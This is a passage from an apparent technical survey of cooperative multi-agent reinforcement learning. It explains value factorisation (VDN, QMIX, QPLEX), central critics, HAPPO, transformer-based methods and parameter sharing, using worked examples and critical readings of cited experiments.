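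Sunehag and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a central learner. They also saw it in agents that learned separate parts of a team value, in a game where two players fetch objects through a single corridor. Independent learners have the same incentive, but the problem is not unique to them. The team's return levels off at about what one agent can achieve alone, which can look respectable, but counting each robot's deliveries reveals the problem immediately.

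### Repairs

Optimistic updates are a simple remedy for mis-coordination. Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate, on the assumption that bad results come from teammates' exploration. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates become 11, 7 and 5 and the column agent's become 11, 7 and 6, so both choose their first action. The method fails when rewards are random, because an action that gives a reward of 20 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise keeps an estimate of 20, although its average reward is 0.2.

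Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that lowers estimates more slowly than it raises them. If the learning rate for results that are worse than expected is a tenth of the rate for better ones, the row agent's estimates for its three actions against a random partner settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, and the column agent's near 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4, so both prefer the first action. Lenient Q-learning ignores many bad results for actions an agent has rarely tried, and fewer as it gains experience with them, but it must store an extra number for every history and action.

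The usual remedies for non-stationarity are training on fresh data, as in PPO, or using a small replay buffer. To reduce credit noise, the designer can reward each robot for its own deliveries, which removes the factor n from the calculation above. But robots may then compete for nearby shelves even when this hurts the team, and Sunehag and colleagues point out that only a small class of added rewards is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

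### Crowding and the size of the floor

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) studied how these problems change with scale. The agents moved on square grids 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, with the same five moves as the warehouse robots, and all headed for a single goal. They occupied between 3% and 50% of the cells, which meant 2 to 288 agents. Yamaguchi trained each of 19 combinations of grid size and density for up to 1,500 episodes with 50 random seeds, and measured how often all the agents reached the goal and the variance of the Q-learning prediction error, a stand-in for non-stationarity.

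Yamaguchi found three regimes. On small, sparse grids, the agents coordinated reliably. In a fragile middle regime, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered. On large or crowded grids, the agents jammed and the success rate fell to nearly zero. The outcome didn't depend only on the number of agents. On the 16-wide grid, 16 agents converged quickly, while 18 agents on the 24-wide grid went through cycles of collapse and recovery. The average prediction error approached zero in every condition, including the jammed ones, so a low error doesn't show that a team has learned to coordinate.

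The evidence for the regimes is weaker than the term "phase" suggests. Success requires every agent to arrive, which is harder for a large team even if its agents are just as competent. If each agent independently arrives in 95% of episodes, two agents both arrive in 90% of episodes, and 288 agents all arrive in fewer than one in a million. The paper is also inconsistent about the jammed regime. It has low stability in the main text but small error variance in the appendix, which should mean high stability.

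The agents were not fully independent either, since they shared one network and one replay buffer of 100,000 records. With two agents on the smallest grid, that buffer holds at least 780 episodes, more than half the training run. With 288 agents, it can hold fewer than two full-length episodes. The age of the training data therefore varied between conditions, and any effect of stale data is mixed with the effects of size and crowding.

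Yamaguchi also removed the identity number from each agent's input, but only on the two smaller grids. The three regimes disappeared, and success no longer depended on density. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the non-stationarity. But Yamaguchi measures drift as the gap between one agent's environment and the average agent's. Identical agents have no such gap, yet their shared policy still changes during training, so each still faces a changing environment.

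## Using central information only during training

A simulator contains every robot's position, observations and latest move, but independent learners ignore most of this. Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the learning algorithm uses this information, while each robot still acts on its own history. The two main approaches are value factorisation, which learns the value of the joint action and splits it among the robots, and actor-critic methods, which give the information to a central critic used only during training.

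### Splitting the team's value

A robot can't act on the team's action value, Q_tot(h, a), because it doesn't know the other robots' histories or moves. Value factorisation therefore builds Q_tot from per-agent values Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) and requires that the robots' separate choices add up to the best joint action:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

Under the individual-global-max condition, the joint action with the highest team value consists of each agent's own highest-value action. With n agents and k actions per agent, finding the best joint action then takes nk comparisons instead of kⁿ. Ten robots with five moves each need 50 comparisons instead of 9,765,625. The saving applies when the team acts and in every Q-learning update.

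The simplest factorisation is a sum, Q_tot = Q₁ + … + Qₙ, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced as value-decomposition networks (VDN). The sum meets the condition because each term depends on only one robot's move. Suppose two robots value their chosen moves at 0.30 and 0.20, receive no reward, and have best next values of 0.40 and 0.30. The sum is 0.50 and, with γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × (0.40 + 0.30) = 0.63, so the algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the gap of 0.13.

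Neither robot receives a reward of its own, but summing Q₁ and Q₂ still helps with credit assignment. If robot 2 delivers a shelf, its history shows that it was carrying one, so Q₂ can account for the reward and Q₁ doesn't have to. Even if the team's reward splits into one part per robot, as it does with deliveries, the sum may only approximate the team's value. One robot's moves can affect what another earns later, for example by blocking its way.

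QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixer. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require only that Q_tot never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

This is enough to meet the condition. If the robots start from any joint action and switch one at a time to their own best moves, no switch can lower Q_tot, so the final joint action is at least as good as the first.

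QMIX enforces the rule by keeping the mixer's weights non-negative. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute those weights from the true state, which lets Q_tot depend on the state in any way. If the state went straight into the mixer, Q_tot could never fall as a state variable increased. After training, the designer discards the mixer and hypernetworks and keeps the per-agent networks.

The mixer adds little to the training time. In StarCraft battles with ten units a side, *SPECTra* (2025) found that computation in the agent networks mattered more. Its version of QMIX has the same number of parameters however many agents it controls. In that test, it had about half as many parameters as one rival method and a third as many as another.

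### A game that a sum gets wrong

Rashid and colleagues compared the two methods on a two-step game. In the first step, agent 1 alone chooses a safe or a risky branch. In the second, both agents choose A or B. The safe branch gives a reward of 7 whatever they choose. The risky branch gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if both choose A. The agents chose actions at random for 5,000 episodes, so both methods trained on every combination about equally often.

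| Choices in the risky branch | True reward | Best possible sum | Learned by VDN | Learned by QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| One A, one B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 or 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Both B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN adds the agents' values together, so switching from A to B must add the same amount whatever the partner does. The true gain is 1 if the partner chooses A and 7 if the partner chooses B, so the best compromise is 4. VDN still ranks "both B" first within the risky branch, but it makes the wrong choice one step earlier. Q-learning passes back the branch's largest estimated value, which is 6.51, less than the 7 from the safe branch. VDN therefore chooses the safe branch and earns 7, while QMIX earns 8.

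This failure depends on the random data. If the agents moved at random on only 10% of steps and otherwise chose B in the risky branch, the errors would fall mostly on the rare combinations. The best possible sum would then value "both B" at 7.985, which is high enough for the agents to choose the risky branch. In a larger game, however, agents that explore so little may never find a good combination.

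Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the game with a fixed dataset and got the same result. They also found that when they trained on recorded expert play in a two-agent task, the mixer's values grew exponentially and its loss rose by several orders of magnitude, while VDN stayed stable. By their analysis, an update enlarges errors if the mixer amplifies its inputs by more than 1/γ, which is only about 1.01 when γ is 0.99. Their remedy is to rescale the values using each batch's average and spread, which doesn't change the solution the algorithm is looking for.

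### What the condition rules out

QMIX cannot represent the reward table of the climbing game from the previous section, because its mixer is monotonic and the row agent's best row depends on the column. Summing the agents' values does no better than independent learning in this game. If all nine cells appear equally often, the best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average reward, so the team chooses row 3 and column 3 for a reward of 5.

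QPLEX can represent any action value that meets the individual-global-max condition. It works with advantages, which measure how far each value falls below the best one. An agent's advantage is 0 for its best action and negative for the others. The mixer multiplies each advantage by a positive weight, which may depend on the whole joint action, and adds the results. In the climbing game, suppose each agent has an advantage of 0 for its first action and −1 for the other two. A weight of 41 reproduces the drop from 11 to −30 when only the column agent switches to its second action, and two weights of 2 reproduce the drop from 11 to 7 when both agents switch to their second action.

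Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that no method that meets the condition can represent the payoffs of the XOR game. In this game, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and they earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Two robots at a narrow doorway face a similar problem, since one must go and the other must wait.

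1. Suppose one agent has a preference, for example Q₁(1) > Q₁(2). By the condition, agent 1 plays action 1 in every best joint action. The pair (2, 1) must then be worth less than the best, but it pays 1, the same as (1, 2).
2. Suppose neither agent has a preference. Every pair then combines two locally best actions, so all four pairs must have the same value, but two pay 1 and two pay 0.

Fu and colleagues also fitted VDN, QMIX and QPLEX to the payoffs with six random seeds, and none reached zero error.

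The theorem shows that these methods can't represent the whole table, but some can still play the game correctly. The best monotonic fit gives (1, 2) a value of 1 and the other three pairs a value of 1/3, so a team using it would choose correctly. QPLEX can approximate the table as closely as desired, for example with values of 1 and 0.99 for the two good pairs. The best fit using a sum, however, gives all four pairs a value of 0.5, so the agents' choices depend on how they break ties. In a longer task, such errors can also distort earlier decisions, as they did in the two-step game.

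Policy gradient methods avoid the problem because they don't need to represent the table. If agents 1 and 2 play action 1 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, and its slope in p is 1 − 2q. When q is 0.4, the slope is positive, so p rises. Once p passes 0.5, q falls, and the agents end up choosing different actions. Fu and colleagues prove that this works if each agent has its own policy. The next section explains why a single shared policy fails.

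### Central critics

In MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), each agent has its own critic, which takes every agent's observations and actions as input. The actor uses only its own agent's observations and outputs a single action, such as a speed. To improve the actor, the algorithm calculates how the critic's estimate would change if only that agent's action changed slightly. Because the critic's input includes the other agents' actions, its estimate can separate the effect of the agent's own action from the effects of its teammates' actions. Separate critics also allow the agents to have different or conflicting rewards.

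COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) uses one central critic for a team with a shared reward. It judges an agent's action by comparing it with the agent's other options while the teammates' actions stay fixed:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. In the climbing game, suppose the column agent plays column 2 and the row agent chooses its rows with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The baseline is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 0 = −2.5, so row 2 gets an advantage of 9.5 and row 1 gets −27.5. If eight other robots added 5 to the shared reward by delivering shelves at the same time, each action's value and the baseline would both rise by 5, and the advantages would stay the same. Subtracting the baseline therefore removes much of the noise from a shared reward.

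However, the baseline doesn't solve the coordination problem. It doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so on average it doesn't change the direction of the update. In the climbing game, the row agent would still prefer row 3 while its partner chooses at random.

MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) uses the same clipped objective as independent PPO but replaces each agent's own critic with a central one. This critic estimates the state value V(s) and doesn't take the joint action as input. Depending on the version, its input is either the simulator's true state or all the agents' observations joined together.

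Suppose each robot's observation takes 36 numbers and its move takes five. If the critic receives all the observations joined together, its input grows with the number of robots as follows.

| Method | Critics | What each critic sees | Inputs per critic, 10 robots | Inputs per critic, 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | One per agent | All observations and all actions | 410 | 4,100 |
| COMA | One | All observations and the other agents' actions | 405 | 4,095 |
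| MAPPO | One | All observations | 360 | 3,600 |

MADDPG has one critic per robot, so the total input to its critics grows from 4,100 numbers to 410,000. A neural network can still handle inputs of this size. The harder problem is that the number of situations a critic must learn to tell apart grows exponentially with the number of robots. Rashid and colleagues consider a fully central critic such as COMA's impractical for more than a handful of agents.

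*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) states that CTDE methods are usually limited to a few dozen agents, and that a critic over the joint state and action needs retraining whenever the number of agents changes. The paper instead trains one policy for each of two types of building, without a central critic, in 26.7 minutes on a 16-core processor. It then uses the same two policies for 7 to 1,000 buildings. However, the method assumes that the agents' dynamics are separate, so it wouldn't suit robots that block each other.

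### Improvements that cancel out

Even with a perfect critic, agents that update at the same time can make the team perform worse. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two agents each choose a number and the team's reward is the product, a₁ × a₂. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with variance 1. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Each update is limited to a KL divergence of 0.5 per agent, so each mean can move by at most 1.

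Agent 1 raises its mean to 0.75 because agent 2's mean is positive, while agent 2 lowers its mean to −0.75 because agent 1's mean was negative. Either change alone would raise the expected reward to 0.1875, but together they lower it to −0.5625. If agent 2 waits until agent 1 has moved, it raises its mean to 1.25, and the expected reward becomes 0.9375.

The advantage decomposition lemma explains why taking turns works. For any order of the agents, it says that

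A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

Each term on the right is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it and assuming the agents after it follow their current policies. The terms are differences between successive averages, so the intermediate averages cancel in the sum. The lemma holds for any cooperative Markov game, whether or not the team's value factorises. If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive gain, the joint action is an improvement.

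The lemma doesn't guarantee that agents find the best joint action. In the climbing game, the best joint action earns 11, but the agents miss it whichever one goes first. Random play earns −3.44 on average. If the row agent goes first, its best choice is row 3, which raises the average to 1.67, a gain of 5.11. The column agent then adds 3.33 by choosing column 3, for a reward of 5. If the column agent goes first, it chooses column 3, and the row agent responds with row 2, for a reward of 6.

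HAPPO (heterogeneous-agent PPO) applies the lemma during training. It updates the agents one at a time, in a new random order each round. To account for earlier updates, it multiplies the joint advantage by the ratio of the earlier agents' new action probabilities to their old ones. If the joint advantage is 0.5 and the first agent's update raises the probability of its recorded action from 0.25 to 0.30, the second agent trains on 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. All agents share one advantage estimate, and after training each agent still needs only its own observations to act.

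In its exact form, this procedure never lowers the team's expected return and converges to a Nash equilibrium. In the climbing game, that equilibrium could be the joint action worth 7. HAPPO only approximates the procedure, and its drawbacks grow with the number of agents. The agents can't update in parallel, and each update multiplies the ratios from earlier ones. Nine earlier ratios of 1.2 give a factor of 5.2, and nine of 0.8 give 0.13.

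HATRPO, a version that limits each agent's KL divergence directly, gives every agent the same limit. In *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2026) divide one total limit among the agents, giving more to those whose updates are expected to bring larger gains. Both of their methods for dividing it improved HATRPO's final performance by more than 22.5%.

### Choosing one agent at a time

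The lemma can also guide how agents act. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which treats the team as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. An encoder reads all the agents' observations, and a decoder then chooses the agents' actions one at a time, each based on the actions already chosen. Training is faster than with HAPPO because the actions are already recorded, so the algorithm can update all the agents' choices in parallel.

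At run time, however, each agent must know the earlier agents' choices and the encoder needs everyone's observations, so MAT is a method for centralised execution by one computer. If robots passed their choices along one by one instead, at 10 milliseconds each, ten robots would take 0.1 seconds per step and a thousand would take 10 seconds. Choosing in order lets the team solve coordination problems that are hard to solve with separate policies. In the XOR game, for example, the first agent can choose at random and the second can pick the other action.

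MAT's memory use grows quickly because its attention mechanism compares every agent with every other, or about a million pairs for 1,024 agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaced attention with a mechanism whose compute grows linearly with the number of agents, and matched MAT's performance. *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses retention, which carries a running summary from one agent to the next and from one time step to the next. It did significantly better than existing methods on 34 of 45 tasks.

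*Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Sable paper, reports tests with up to 128 agents in a standard foraging game and up to 1,024 in Neom, an environment the team built for the purpose. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the 80 GB of memory available. Independent PPO fitted in memory and started well, but its performance fell as training went on. Sable held a steady return of about 25, which the paper interprets as 40% to 50% of the agents reaching their targets.

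These results support the claim about memory use better than the claim about coordination. Neom is a simple task in which agents arrange themselves into a repeating one-dimensional pattern, and each agent observes whether it is in the right position. On smaller teams, where MAT could still run, Sable's lead was small. Sable's advantage on standard tasks came from its ability to remember earlier time steps, since a version without that ability did about as well as MAT. To save memory with very large teams, Sable trains on single time steps and processes the agents in groups, so it gives up much of what made it better than MAT.

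Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025), in *Oryx*, adapted Sable to learn from fixed datasets, for teams that can't practise in a simulator.

### Which method suits which task

The table's suggestions are for settings where a simulator or a shared training phase is available. They are starting points, and several are based on small games or a single set of experiments.

| Task | Method to try first | Main risk |
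|---|---|---|
| Few possible actions, and agents' contributions mostly add up | VDN | It undervalues outcomes that need several agents to act together |
| Few possible actions, and each agent's best action rarely depends on what teammates do at that moment | QMIX | Its values can diverge when it learns from fixed data |
| Few possible actions, and a mismatch is costly | QPLEX | It can represent the best joint action, but the agents still have to find it |
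| Several equally good ways to divide roles | HAPPO, or MAPPO with separate policies | The team may settle on a poor equilibrium |
| Continuous actions and conflicting rewards, with few agents | MADDPG | The total input to its critics grows with the square of the team's size |
| Similar agents with a shared reward, up to a few dozen | MAPPO | All agents receive the same credit for the team's result |
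| One controller at run time, with a fast and reliable link | MAT, or Sable for hundreds of agents | A lost link stops the team, and the evidence beyond 128 agents comes from one simple task |

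## Sharing one policy network among all agents

Under parameter sharing, all agents use and train one set of network weights. With separate networks, each robot in a group that moves shelves would have to learn from scratch how to carry one around a corner, even though they all need the same skill. Most of the methods in the previous section allow parameter sharing, and Fu and colleagues note that most multi-agent policy gradient work already uses it.

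*Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) traces parameter sharing to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer brought it to deep networks in 2017, at about the same time as Chu and Ye.

### One network, one batch

With PPO and ten robots, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Each robot carries a copy of the same policy network, feeds it its own observations and chooses its own move.
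2. After 400 steps, the algorithm puts all the robots' records into one batch of 4,000.
3. It computes the clipped PPO objective for every record and averages the results.
4. It takes a gradient step on the single set of weights, and every robot receives the new copy.

Execution remains decentralised, because a robot needs only its copy of the network and its own history.

A shared policy network has the same number of weights however many agents use it. If a robot's observation is 36 numbers and the network has two hidden layers of 64 units and five outputs, it has 6,853 weights. Ten separate networks would have 68,530 weights in total and a hundred would have 685,300, while a shared network has 6,853 in both cases.

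Each step of the environment also yields n training samples for the network. They carry less information than n independent samples would, since the robots share a floor and a reward, but pooling them reduces the noise from the shared reward. In the earlier delivery example, a robot in a team of ten needed about 2,000 periods of each of two habits to tell which was better. Suppose each robot picks one of the habits at random in every period. The errors in the ten robots' comparisons are then almost unrelated. A shared network in effect averages the comparisons, which cuts the variance by a factor of ten, so the team needs only about 200 periods of each habit. This works only if the same habit is better for every robot.

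Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) found a result that fits this explanation in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*. In a StarCraft battle with ten units of three types and one team reward, separate networks reached a return of 72 and one shared network reached 129. They suggest that sharing helps to divide up a team reward, though they didn't test this separately.

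### What identical policies cannot do

Kuba and colleagues prove that sharing can also greatly reduce the team's reward. In their one-step game, an even number of agents, n, each choose action 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time.

All the agents see the same thing, so a shared policy gives each of them the same probability p of choosing 0. They draw their actions independently, so each winning joint action has probability p^(n/2) (1 − p)^(n/2). The expected reward is therefore

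J(p) = 2 p^(n/2) (1 − p)^(n/2) = 2 [p(1 − p)]^(n/2)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best possible reward, however long the agents train, is therefore 2 × (1/4)^(n/2), or 2/2ⁿ. That is 0.5 for two agents (the XOR game from the previous section), 0.125 for four, and about 0.002 for ten.

The game is an extreme case because it rewards only two of the 2ⁿ joint actions. If it rewarded any even split of the agents between the two actions, ten agents with a shared policy could earn 252/1,024, or about 0.25, on average. Real robots also seldom receive identical inputs. If one robot stands to the left of a doorway and another to the right, a shared policy can send the left one through first. The limit matters when agents need to behave differently but their inputs don't distinguish them.

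### Adding an identity

Agent indication removes the limit by adding each agent's identity to the network's input. The identity is usually one-hot, a list of n numbers with a 1 in the agent's own position and 0 everywhere else. In the game above, the shared network can then choose 0 for agents in the first half and 1 for the rest, which earns a reward of 1 every time.

Terry and colleagues prove the general result in two steps. Attaching the number i to every observation of agent i changes nothing about the task, but no two agents can now receive the same input. Any set of separate policies π₁, …, πₙ can then be written as one policy:

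π(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o)

If each agent has an optimal individual policy, the combined policy reproduces all of them. The agents may have different rewards and action sets. If the action sets differ in size, the designer gives the network as many outputs as the largest set needs, and agents with fewer actions ignore the extra outputs.

Terry and colleagues describe this as allowing "convergence to optimal policies", but they prove only that an optimal shared policy exists. The proof assumes that the shared policy can be any function of an agent's observation and identity. It doesn't show that a particular learning algorithm would find the optimal policy, or how large a network and how much experience would be needed.

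A one-hot identity adds few weights. Each robot adds one input, which means 64 more weights in the example network, and the network for a hundred robots has 13,253 weights in total. However, the identity ties the network to a fixed list of robots, because a new robot has no trained input of its own.

Fu and colleagues tested the effect in a small game where two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time. Plain sharing scored −0.64, while sharing with identities and separate networks both scored −0.48, the best possible score.

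When observations are images, the form of the agent's identity can make a large difference to reward. Terry and colleagues tuned it along with other settings in five games. In a game about mining gold, marking the agent's type with an extra all-black or all-white layer reached a reward of 40, compared with 12 for the best alternative. In a game with two identical agents, six of the ten best configurations used no identity.

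### Why an identity may not be enough

A network that could behave differently for each robot may still fail to learn to do so. With a one-hot identity, the first layer computes

W o + wᵢ + b

where o is the observation, W and b are the same for every robot, and wᵢ is the set of weights attached to robot i's identity. The identity therefore only shifts each hidden unit by a constant. The weights that process the observation, W, are the same for all robots. Later layers can turn the shift into different behaviour, because it affects which units are active, but they have to learn this from gradients that mix all the robots' experience.

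Those gradients can conflict. Suppose seven robots would do better if some weight in W were higher, each with a gradient of +1, and three would do better if it were lower, each with a gradient of −1. The average gradient is +0.4, so the weight rises and the three robots get worse.

Christianos and colleagues looked for this problem in a task where agents have to move to the landmark of their own colour but can't see that colour, though an agent's identity is enough to work it out from experience. With ten agents, a shared network that was given agents' identities did much worse once there were three colours, although separate networks learned the task easily. Widening the shared network didn't fix this, even when the number of weights grew in proportion to the number of colours. They therefore conjecture that the cause is interference between the agents' updates rather than too small a network,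 but they did not measure the conflict between gradients directly.

Giving every agent its own network avoids the interference, but each network then gets only one agent's data. Fu and colleagues compared the options with PPO on ten StarCraft maps. On the hardest ones, sharing with identities usually did best:

| StarCraft map | Separate networks | One network, no identities | One network with identities |
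|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 44% | 35% | 89% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 11% | 80% | 88% |
| 10 units of 3 types (MMM2) | 13% | 92% | 91% |

In five of six football drills with small teams, however, separate networks did about as well as sharing with identities, or better. In an easy counter-attack drill, for example, their median win rate over six runs was 92%, compared with 80% for sharing with identities.

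Kuba and colleagues found clearer evidence against sharing in simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. Forcing the parts to share weights made HATRPO's training less stable and its final performance worse, and performance dropped more with six agents than with two. A robot's legs and arms have different jobs, while most units in a StarCraft battle do well by attacking the same enemy.

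### Sharing within groups

Selective parameter sharing gives one network to each group of similar agents. If the designer doesn't know the groups, the method of Christianos and colleagues finds them before training starts:

1. All the agents act at random, and the algorithm records their observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder network turns each agent's identity into a short list of numbers.
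3. A decoder network uses that list, with the agent's current observation and action, to predict its next observation and reward. The list is the decoder's only clue to which agent it is dealing with, so it comes to describe how that agent's rewards and movements differ from those of others.
4. A standard clustering algorithm groups agents with similar lists.

Each group then trains its own network. Christianos and colleagues tested the method on a version of RWARE with two colours of shelf. A robot earns a reward only for delivering shelves of its own colour, and the two kinds of robot have different sets of actions. They also ran the landmark task with 200 agents of four types. The table gives the best return during training, summed over the agents and averaged over runs.

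| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with identities | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| Warehouse, 8 robots | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| Landmarks, 200 agents | Too costly to run | −6,825 | −4,086 | −2,523 |

Separate networks failed in the larger warehouses, where rewards are so rare that a robot learning alone hardly ever sees one. With 16 robots, the standard deviation between runs was 15.1 for identities and 3.2 for groups. All these experiments used a single actor-critic algorithm, and taking the maximum over training makes unstable methods look better than they are. On the StarCraft battle with ten units, the results for groups (179) and identities (168) were within a standard deviation of each other.

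Grouping splits the data, so with K equal groups each network learns from only 1/K of the samples. The clustering also depends on random behaviour before training, so it can't detect differences that appear only later, for example when identical robots need to take on different roles.

### Different subnetworks, weights or spectra

Some newer methods keep one network but let each agent use it differently.

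*Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) groups agents in the same way as selective sharing, then gives each group a fixed mask that turns off some of the network's hidden units. Groups still share many weights, so experience from one can help another. With 30 agents of three types, masks need no more trained weights than one shared network, while selective sharing needs three times as many and separate networks need 30 times as many. Masks did best in a foraging task where the agents' jobs were similar, but separate networks did slightly better in the landmark task.

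Hypernetworks, which QMIX uses to compute its mixer's weights, can also generate the weights of a policy. *CASH* (Fu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives all robots a shared encoder that summarises their observations. For each robot, a shared hypernetwork takes its observation, its capabilities (such as speed and water capacity) and those of its teammates, and generates the weights of the layers that choose its action. This gets around the limit of a one-hot identity, because the weights that process the information differ between robots. It also works for new robots, because the hypernetwork takes their capabilities as input, not their place on a list.

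When trained with MAPPO on a firefighting task with three robots, CASH and a simpler shared network that received the capabilities as extra inputs both succeeded in 71% of attempts with familiar teams. With robots whose capabilities fell outside the training range, CASH succeeded in 68% and the simpler network in 43%. In a mining task with four robots, the simpler network did slightly better on familiar teams (100% against 98%) and worse on unfamiliar ones (74% against 83%). CASH used 60% to 80% fewer trained weights. The gaps on unfamiliar teams varied considerably between runs, and both tasks used small teams.

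*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) uses a variant called spectral sharing, which factors each weight matrix as W = U diag(s) Vᵀ. All agents share U and V, and each singular value in s sets how much one pair of columns from U and V contributes to W. Agents differ only in how they scale part of s. Each agent learns a threshold for each value in that part and scales the value by a mask, which is the value divided by the largest one, minus the threshold, or zero if that is negative.

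For example, suppose the values are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. A robot with thresholds of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 gets masks of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Another robot with thresholds of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 uses 0.9, 0 and 0.02. The two robots therefore rely on different patterns, although they share all of them. An extra training term encourages agents to use different values.

The savings are largest in big teams. For one hidden layer with a 64 × 64 weight matrix, ignoring biases, the formulas in *Prism* give these counts:

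| Design | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| One shared matrix | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Spectral sharing | 8,896 | 14,656 |
| Separate matrices | 40,960 | 409,600 |
| One shared matrix plus a trained mask on every weight for each robot | 45,056 | 413,696 |

A trained mask on every weight therefore takes slightly more memory than separate networks, although the robots still benefit from each other's data.

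Kim and colleagues found the same split as earlier work. Full sharing beat separate networks in foraging and StarCraft but lost to them in robots with different body parts. Spectral sharing was competitive in both settings. They reported memory use for up to 1,024 agents, but the foraging and StarCraft experiments had three and five agents. They also tested only algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, so it is unclear how well spectral sharing works with MAPPO.

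### Exploration under a shared policy

A shared network also learns from every agent's exploration at once. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns more than 1, and the cooperator earns less than 0. One Q-network chose each agent's move, based on the last moves of that agent and its neighbours.

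The agents explored heavily at first and less as training went on. Averaged over 30 runs, the more they explored early in training, the less they cooperated afterwards, and the effect was strongest when the reward for defecting was high. Training was stable and the network's values stayed within bounds, but the gap between its values for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. Old data probably wasn't the main cause, because the replay buffer held only the last 100 steps.

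Weng and Lee then split the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation became less sensitive to exploration, which they interpret as evidence that sharing was part of the problem. But the groups cooperated far less to begin with, and they had to lower the threshold for collapse from 55% cooperation to 15%, so this is weak support for splitting up identical agents. Adding the current level of exploration and the progress of training to the input worked better, and cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased.

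The result may not carry over to a warehouse team. These agents earned individual payoffs, and defecting is always the better choice in a single round, so a loss of cooperation isn't necessarily a learning error. Robots that share a reward gain nothing by undermining each other. Still, giving a shared network the agents' exploration rate as an input is easy and worth trying if performance drops when exploration increases.

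### A procedure

For a new team, a reasonable order of work is:

1. **Start with one network and identities.** If robots will join or leave later, use their type or capabilities instead of a number. Pad the outputs if the robots have different sets of actions.
2. **Record results for each robot and each type.** If one type does much worse than the rest, the other types' updates may be drowning out its own.
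3. **Swap the identities.** Feed the trained network the same recorded observations with different identities and compare the probabilities it gives each move. If robots with different jobs get almost the same probabilities, the network is ignoring the identity. For robots with the same job, this is no cause for concern.
4. **Train separate networks on a small version of the task.** If they do clearly better, sharing is probably holding the team back. If they do worse, the cause could be a lack of data, as in the coloured warehouse, so a poor result here doesn't show that full sharing is best.
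5. **Split by group.** Use known types where possible and clustering where not. When in doubt, choose more groups: with nine warehouse robots of three colours, Christianos and colleagues found that too many groups did little harm, while too few lowered returns.
6. **Repeat the clustering with recent data if jobs diverge during training.** Christianos and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for groups formed too early, but they did not test it.

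## Hundreds or thousands of agents: averages and neighbourhoods

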